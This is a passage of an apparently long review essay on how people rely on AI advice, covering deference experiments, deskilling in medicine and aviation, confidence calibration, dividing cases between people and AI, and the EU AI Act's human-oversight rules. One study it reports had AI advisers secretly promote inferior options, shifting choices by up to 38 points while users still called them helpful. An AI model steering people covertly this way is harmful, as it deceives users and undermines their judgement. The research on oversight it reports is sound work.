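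新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind comparing this to subliminal manipulation, which seems too strong, since the agent argued openly and the analysts could read every word and disagree. Repeating a good argument isn't a sign of manipulation either, because people often forget to credit a colleague they learned something from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

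Even if the agent persuaded every analyst, it differed from a helpful colleague. When a colleague points out a shadow on a scan, the radiologist learns something about the patient, because the colleague wouldn't have pointed it out if it weren't there. An analyst learned nothing of that kind from the agent's case for yield per hectare. Had the coin landed the other way, she would have heard an equally honest case for yield per operating cost and, most of the time, accepted that instead. She had a reason for her choice, but she had it because of the coin, and it is harder to say whether the reason was still her own. Arguably, people get many of their professional opinions by similar accidents, such as which university they attended, but an analyst's training at least gives her a consistent view that she can defend and revise over a career. Here, a different coin flip could have led her to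 defend the opposite view that same afternoon.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary on the study, concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI doesn't fully reveal its influence. Another experiment supports this. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people make everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, with advice from an AI. Some of the advisers were secretly meant to promote an inferior option. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that these advisers shifted people's preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 79% said so of the other. Their mistake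 is easier to excuse than the analysts', because the advisers were set up to mislead them.

### How far the analysts' results go

A sample of only 50 people is enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points, but it leaves the effect on the final recommendation uncertain. IT之家 reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference between, say, senior and junior analysts. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out, which makes registration a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the data.

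The setting may have encouraged deference. The cooperative was fictional, the work took about an hour, and no analyst would have to defend the report to farmers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected wrong advice more often when they had money at stake and learned whether they were right, and a professional reputation matters more than the 20 cents at stake there. But real analysts also work under deadlines, often on questions they don't much care about. The agent may also have been more insistent than usual, because its instructions told it to argue for one side of every decision. An assistant that only lists the options would presumably have less influence.

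IT之家 also reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% is about six of them, and according to 新智元 they had chosen not to use it. They may have differed from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the task, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent. It is still quite plausible that an agent prevents coding errors, and that its users therefore do better wherever there is a right answer while leaving most of the judgement calls to the agent.

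In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, though they finished less of the test. This study was also small, but it suggests that expertise helps people notice when work is wrong. The analysts' expertise did not protect them in the same way when an option was only one of two good ones.

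### Who plans and who executes

Records of ordinary use seem to show people much more in control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

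The analysts' four choices were mostly about which approach to take, so they seem to count as planning. If people really make 70% of planning decisions, it is surprising that a coin flip could settle 72% of those in the experiment.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two studies measure different things. A classifier has to infer who made a decision from a transcript of what the user and the agent wrote. Suppose an analyst asks which measure of productivity to use, the agent recommends yield per hectare and gives three good reasons, and she replies, "Fine, use yield per hectare." A classifier could reasonably credit the decision to her, because she gave the instruction. The experiment would count her reply as evidence of deference if analysts tended to choose a different measure when the agent recommended that one instead. The transcript can't show what she would have written if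 the agent had argued for a different measure.

The sessions also differ from the experiment because most involved building, fixing or running software, and users often start such work knowing what they want. A shop owner who asks for a page that lists her opening hours has made the main planning decision before the agent writes anything. The analysts in the experiment worked on somebody else's question with an agent instructed to argue. The experiment therefore does not show that users of Claude Code have little say in what they build.

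In the logs, a typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and experts' sessions more often ended in success. A user who knows exactly what she wants can let the agent work for longer without losing control of the result, so the amount of work an agent does is a poor measure of how much it decides.

The line between planning and execution is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. An analyst might choose to measure yield per hectare, ask for an estimate and leave the code to the agent. The agent then has to decide whether to drop farms with missing records or fill in likely values. If struggling farms keep worse records, dropping them could make the advice service look better than it is. In a log, this choice could easily look like one of the many execution decisions that people leave to Claude. Data analysis and writing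 together grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the seven months, so more of the decisions made in the code are likely to be of this kind.

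## Whether people keep the skill that judgement needs

An analyst can object to how an agent handled missing records only if she can read its code and knows why the choice matters. She probably learned both by doing such work herself, and she gets less practice once an agent does it for her. Her ability to do the task alone or notice the AI's mistakes can decline even as her performance with the tool improves. Most experiments apply the outcome test within a single session, so they measure performance with the tool but not how a year of using it affects that ability.

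### Help today, checking tomorrow

Suppose a radiologist handles 1,000 scans a year for two years (all the numbers are invented). An AI drafts a report on each scan and gets 50 a year wrong. She checks the drafts and at first catches 80% of the errors. Working alone, she would get 10% of scans wrong. In the first year she can either check all 1,000 drafts, or read 200 scans without the AI to stay in practice and check drafts for the other 800. In the second year she checks all 1,000 drafts either way. Assume that checking drafts isn't enough practice to maintain her skill, so if that is all she does in the first year, she catches only 40% of the AI's errors in the second.

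| In the first year she | Errors left, year one | AI errors she catches, year two | Errors left, year two | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks drafts only | 10 | 40% | 30 | 40 |
| Also reads 200 scans alone | 28 | 80% | 10 | 38 |

Practice causes 18 extra errors in the first year and prevents 20 in the second, so it is worth having by a margin of two errors. A clinic that looked only at the first year would stop it.

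If the AI instead gets only 20 drafts in 1,000 wrong, practice adds about 19 errors in the first year and prevents only 8 in the second, so a clinic that wanted the fewest errors would be right to drop the practice. But if a new scanner later made the AI less accurate and it got 200 drafts wrong, a radiologist who hadn't practised would miss 120 of those errors, compared with 40 for one who had.

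Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, find the same pattern in a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much checking skill to maintain. In one example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors the organisation catches from 86.8% to 99.3%. Managers then stop routine practice, even though they foresee the loss of skill. When the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker. Retraining after a failure also comes late. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period, they must start with 37% more skill than the job requires.

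Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how far to involve workers when the AI usually does the job better. The firm needs less human backup as the AI becomes more reliable. But workers in the model learn most from a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is moderate. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may favour more skilled ones, whom it attracts by offering jobs that build valuable skills, and beginners could then get the least practice.

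### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry long before language models, mainly about industrial plant operators. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure probably means that something unusual is wrong, so she needs more skill than she did before automation. But she has had less practice, because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

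An operator who has to step in also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that feel. Watching the machine isn't a good substitute, because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

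She also warned that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Most senior radiologists who check an AI's drafts today likewise trained without AI.

Evidence from aviation supports the argument. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total flying experience was.

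*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose users hand over the work that would have given them an understanding of the problem. Some of the evidence it cites is weak. One study, which measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, had only 54 participants, and other researchers have criticised its analysis.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

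In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the AI on some dates and not on others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% of the 648 they did without it afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

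This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they looked. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the expected number of adenomas, but a larger share were men, who tend to have more. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was larger at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

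Some other results are hard to explain by a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per colonoscopy did not change. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the rate before it arrived. The rates with and without AI would both have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse through exposure to it.

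Three months is also a short time for doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's markers and paid less attention on days without them, which is close to what the researchers suspect. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggest that doctors with a reliable AI might search each image less closely and spend more effort exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

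Later studies have not found the same decline, though they used different designs. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
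|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed detectably between the first phase and the last. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary lapse in attention could explain both results. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

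A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors did not get worse at colonoscopies done without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on that study, points out that it covered a single centre and that the AI's developers were on the research team. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers say that studies of deskilling differ too much for a definite conclusion.

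### Learning with an AI at hand

Someone who learns a job with an AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that experienced doctors lose skills, because researchers can randomly assign learners to train with or without AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a code library none of them knew. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, engineers who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the AI finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be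 due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Engineers without the AI made more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that they learned by fixing them.

The researchers also used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
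|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left all the code to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Engineers who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 points higher on a quiz. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. Because the quiz came straight after the task, it also doesn't measure what they remembered a month later.

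*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fractions. People practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had had access to the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

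People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so these participants had presumably missed some practice or become less willing to try. In the first experiment, participants who had been given the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. The second experiment found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist.

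A tutoring design can prevent much of the loss of skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two versions of GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One version behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other, GPT Tutor, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. During practice, students with the ordinary version did 48% better than students without AI, and those with the tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely removed this loss, but its users did only roughly as well in the exam as students who had never had AI.

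### Managers' practical wisdom

There is no test of how well a manager handles a dispute between two colleagues, as there is of what someone has learned about fractions. In a 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Dirk Lindebaum and three co-authors call this kind of skill managerial phronesis, the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. The article presents a theory and does not measure anyone's wisdom.

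The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theory in which using AI can either weaken or improve managers' judgement. Managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut. They stop asking questions and seeking other views, so they learn less from each problem and come to depend on the AI for the next one. Managers who know they will have to justify their decisions may instead use AI to challenge their assumptions. Because the AI often can't explain its answers well, they have to work out the missing reasons themselves, which improves their judgement.

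The first path is plausible, and the programming trial gives it some indirect support. But learning a code package in half an hour is very different from learning to manage people over years. The second path depends on managers noticing when an explanation is inadequate. Current models give fluent reasons for almost anything, and most of the analysts who deferred to an agent repeated its arguments as their own. A manager who has to justify a decision could do the same and learn very little.

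If managers lost this skill, the outcome test might not reveal it, because many of their decisions can't be scored against a right answer. A manager who no longer knew what her staff cared about could still send them well-argued decisions. She would fail the authorship test, and would struggle to pass it again because she would have few reasons of her own to base decisions on.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

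Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people regret being slow at long division, since a calculator does it better and leaves them free to think about the problem. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot, and see no harm in a doctor practising one part of a task less to do another part better.

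People can safely lose most of their skill at mental arithmetic because calculators almost never make mistakes. They still need to catch their own typing errors, for example by knowing that 347 × 28 should be around 10,000, but that is much easier than working out the exact answer. Generative AI makes more mistakes than a calculator, and it can also supply the reasoning that a calculator leaves to its user. Margondai and colleagues say this might make it more harmful to people's skills than earlier tools were, but that the question is still open.

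The comparison with arithmetic fails when people still need the fading skill to detect the machine's errors. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and say that the shift becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when automation is missing, degraded or misleading. The nuclear industry already takes steps to preserve such abilities. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. They add that people may not have to keep doing all the old work, because simulations or other exercises may preserve the skill of checking.

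Even people who keep all their skill can't catch every mistake an AI makes. Bainbridge noted that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person monitoring it has no good way to tell which decisions to accept, and she called this an impossible task. A fully skilled radiologist could take over if the AI stopped working, and would notice if it reported a fracture in the wrong leg, but she could not reliably catch its mistakes about patterns too faint for any radiologist to see.

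## Arrangements meant to keep judgement with the person

A radiologist who keeps her skills through practice may still accept an AI's answer without judging the scan herself. Designers try to prevent this by changing when she sees the answer, what is shown with it, or which cases reach her. Such changes made people's reliance on AI more appropriate in seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, made it less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

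### Deciding before the AI answers

The simplest arrangement is for the person to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Once she has read it, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell what she would have thought without it.

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, people answer before they see the AI's answer, but an experiment in which everybody answers first can't show whether answering first helps. The trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders and found no clear difference in doctors' overall scores. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors answered first and kept just over half of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Committing to an answer may have made them stubborn, but the trial had no group that saw the AI's answer first for comparison.

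Having people answer before they see the AI's answer might also stop them from getting lazy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had Americans judge whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate in view from the start. When people could see the estimate, they spent about four seconds less on a statement and looked things up less often. But this hardly affected the quality of their own evidence, so answering first would have gained them little. The estimated chance that their own evidence alone would lead them to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on average, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as very probably false.

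Recording a view first therefore helps meet the authorship test, but there is little evidence so far that it helps meet the outcome test. It takes time, and a doctor in a hurry can type the first thing that occurs to her. The software should also hide her answer from the AI, because the AI's analysis might otherwise lean towards it.

Some designs use cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick, automatic response to push people to think. For example, the software might hold back the AI's answer for half a minute, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such features on people making decisions about nutrition and found that the features reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than simple explanations did.

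However, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than people who dislike it, who are presumably the most likely to accept an answer unread. Many users would probably switch the feature off if a company let them.

Thinking first can help meet both tests, because it gives the person reasons of her own and helps her catch bad advice. But it improves decisions only if she doesn't also reject too much good advice. Suppose an AI gets 5 scans in 100 wrong, and a forced pause helps her catch 2 more of those errors. If the pause also leads her to wrongly overrule the AI on 2 of the other 95, she makes as many errors as before.

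### The best case for each side

A pause gives people time to think of objections, but they may not think of any. In the trial with analysts, the agent argued for an option chosen by coin toss, and the analysts usually adopted it. An agent could instead make the best case for measuring yield per hectare and the best case for yield per operating cost, using a coin toss only to decide which to present first, and leave the choice to the analyst.

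Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is somewhat encouraging because even a chatbot that mostly took the user's side brought people with opposite leanings closer together. But neither this experiment nor the study of the analysts tested an assistant that argues equally well for both sides, so its effect on deference is still unknown.

Such advice would mainly help meet the authorship test. Two analysts with different priorities could read the same pair of arguments and reasonably choose differently. Where there is a right answer, treating both sides equally could do harm. If a liver mass is almost certainly benign, an eloquent argument that it is cancer might lead to a needless biopsy. The AI would still choose which sides to present, so an analyst given excellent arguments for two measures of productivity might never consider a third, such as yield per hour worked.

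Measuring how much people rely on such an assistant would also be harder. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user may accept a language model's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and that it's unclear which counts as reliance. Researchers could still randomise the order of the two cases, or how well the AI writes each one, and check whether people's choices change.

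### Saying how sure the AI is

A fluent draft reads much the same whether the AI has strong evidence or almost none. If each draft came with a confidence level, a radiologist would know which ones to check most carefully. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated, which means that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky based their estimates on the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false". They sorted these raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. Following these estimates gave the right answer 73.3% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o to write down a probability instead, accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely better than the 66% they would have got by calling every statement true. The confidence an assistant states can therefore leave out much of the information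 in its internal scores.

Users may not need an exact figure. In the same study, people did just as well when the AI's estimate could take only three values, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". *Why not both?* (2023) found that knowing the AI's confidence helped people mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident, so someone who is confidently wrong is harder to help.

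General warnings seem to do very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

Training may contribute to unwarranted certainty in AI systems, since the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future research, that developers could change the rewards used in training to discourage it. They have not tested this.

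Expressions of uncertainty mainly help with the outcome test. They help with authorship only indirectly, by showing a person where her own judgement is most needed. The analysts' choices had no probability of being right that could be reported. A label such as "competent analysts disagree about this" would have been more useful, but these experiments did not include that kind of message.

### Explanations and sources

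Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People also thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions, even though seeing the AI's reasoning gave them a chance to look for flaws in it. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies that people could notice.

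Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. If the liver report says that the mass "has a benign appearance overall", the radiologist can only agree or disagree. If it says that the edge is smooth on image 34 and that the mass hasn't grown since last year's scan, she can check both claims in a minute. Knowing which evidence the AI used could also help her avoid correlation neglect.

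An explanation that she can check may help meet both tests. One that only persuades her makes her rely more on whatever the AI recommends, so it improves her decisions only if the AI is usually right. It may also make it harder to tell whether a decision is her own, since she can give reasons for it, as the analysts could, even if she had none until the AI supplied them.

### Paying for accuracy

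Some people accept bad advice because they have little reason to check it. Money and immediate feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more bad advice, though they still rejected less than half of it.

Paying people for accuracy may not help if they don't realise they need to check. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, everyone earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance to win another $20, with better odds for more accurate estimates. Even so, 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. The experiment did not vary the pay, so people might have done even worse without it.

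Rewarding people for accuracy helps meet the outcome test, but it can weaken their authorship of decisions. Suppose the benefits office paid its clerk for every correct decision. The AI is right more often than he is, so unless he can tell which claims it gets wrong, he would earn most by accepting all its recommendations. Rewards for accuracy can't be used for choices like the analysts', which have no correct answer.

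### Dividing the cases

In all these arrangements, the person sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. An organisation could instead let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. This prevents people from overruling good answers in the AI's cases and lets them concentrate on the cases where they have most to add.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to find the best division without trying every possibility. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that the statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" otherwise, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that probability. The best accuracy available at each *x* is then:

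*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

A person should decide if *V*(*x*) is the largest of the three, and the AI should decide otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know whether people do badly because they are biased, overconfident or lazy, since *V* already includes these effects. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the AI decides.

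To measure *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 people to check 30 statements each based on Wikipedia. Participants could see GPT-4o's probability for each statement and were allowed to look things up. The table shows three points on the curve the researchers estimated.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
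| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident than that. The researchers then tested several arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The time in the table is averaged over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
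| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

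Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than giving them all to the AI or all to people assisted by it, and it took less than half the human time that assisted people needed for all of them. Seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference for the cases that people decided. Even the best formula for combining people's estimates with the AI's would have reached only 75.3%, so recording people's views and feeding them into the system would have added little.

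When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did, mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI too little weight. Professionals may know their own abilities better but be more suspicious of outside advice, so the best division of work between them and the AI could be different. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre, Moehring suggests training people to reason better about probabilities, which he calls hard. The fact-checking study did not test such training.

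In August 2026 the researchers updated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With internet access, it got 86.4% of the statements right by itself. They predict that the best division of cases would raise this only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the cases, compared with 45% with GPT-4o. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

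Dividing cases between people and an AI serves the outcome test. It serves the authorship test only for the cases that people still decide, and fully only if they decide those without the AI. Choosing which cases go to the AI is also a judgement, though about a policy rather than a patient. The fact-checking researchers counted both kinds of error equally, which a clinic screening for cancer shouldn't do. Vara's system divides cases this way, clearing normal mammograms by itself. If it clears a scan wrongly, no radiologist sees that scan to catch the error, and those who read the others get less practice with normal ones.

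Deciding which outputs need human review is harder when an AI produces written work and a second AI checks it. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) tried simple rules that released an answer without human review if the checker consistently scored it highly. The rules either let through more than the permitted 5% of errors or released at most 1.30% of the work. Cho and Sun's own method sets the threshold using experts' grades on a sample of outputs, so the experts exercise their judgement in setting the rule rather than in each case.

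An organisation may also have to decide whether to show people an AI's output. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to derive a rule for this. It recommends hiding the output of a weak AI, showing that of a moderately good one and letting a strong one decide alone. In the model, some distrust of a weak AI protects people from its influence. The rule is theoretical, and whether an AI counts as strong depends on the people who use it.

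### A legal duty to review

Laws can require a person to stay involved even where an AI would do better alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

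The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply these systems in a form that lets people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

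The clerk in the benefits office could meet all these conditions. He might have taken a course on automation bias, know how to override the system, and still approve every decision it makes. His approval would make things worse in one respect, because a claimant would believe somebody had considered her case. If the office admitted the decision was automatic, she would at least know what to challenge.

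*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A clerk who has two minutes for each claim can't do much about the bias even if he knows about it. General warnings have a weak effect, which also suggests that telling people about automation bias won't do much to prevent it.

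A duty to review gives somebody the authority to stop a bad decision, and it can make that person answerable for letting one through. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for submitting citations invented by an AI, treating this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. A lawyer who knows this has a good reason to look up every case. But many of an AI's other mistakes are harder to check than a citation.

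For systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses, but both may well make the same mistake if they start from the system's match and the same blurred photograph.

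Article 14 protects a person's power to decide differently from the AI, which the authorship test requires, but it can't ensure that her own reasons determine the decision. Whether it also helps meet the outcome test depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the AI and whether she catches the most harmful errors.

A regulator could check whether reviewers are using their own judgement. It could add cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, which would test outcomes. It could also give different reviewers opposite recommendations on the same case and see whether their decisions follow the recommendations. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require either check. Both would have to use old or invented cases, since no office should risk sending a real claimant a deliberately wrong decision.

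## The economic argument that imitation leads to replacement

Article 14 will keep a person involved in some high-risk decisions. In most other work, employers choose how much to leave to a machine, and cost matters a great deal to them. Some economists think that the ambition to build machines that imitate people pushes employers towards replacing workers. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) sets out this argument.

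Economists use "augment" and "automate" to describe work in general, not only decisions. In this debate, a machine augments workers if it lets them do things they couldn't do before, and automates their work if it does what they already do.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson's argument has four premises:

1. A machine that matches people at a task is a substitute for them, so employers can replace them and often will.
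2. Workers whom an employer can replace lose economic and political bargaining power.
3. Machines that extend what people can do create more new value than machines that copy it.
4. Engineers, executives and lawmakers nevertheless have too much incentive to automate.

Erik Brynjolfsson concludes that wealth and power could end up with whoever controls the machines, leaving everyone else without the power to change this. He calls that outcome the Turing Trap, after Turing's imitation game.

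The first premise is mainly about how closely a machine matches human performance. A friendly voice doesn't by itself let a machine replace any workers, and a machine can replace people without seeming human. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the automatic telephone switch, which Almon Strowager invented in the 19th century. Over 200,000 Americans once worked as switch operators, and that job has almost disappeared.

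The second premise draws on the economics of incomplete contracts. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever controls something the business needs has bargaining power when something unexpected happens. Workers often have this power because of what they know. An insurance clerk who can spot forged receipts can bargain for a raise because the company would lose her knowledge if she quit. If an AI system learns to spot them from her past decisions, the company owns a copy of that knowledge and needs her less.

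Brynjolfsson also sees a political risk in replacing workers. A government could tax a fully automated economy and share out the proceeds, but people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position if those in control later stopped sharing. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, and the winners went back on the deal.

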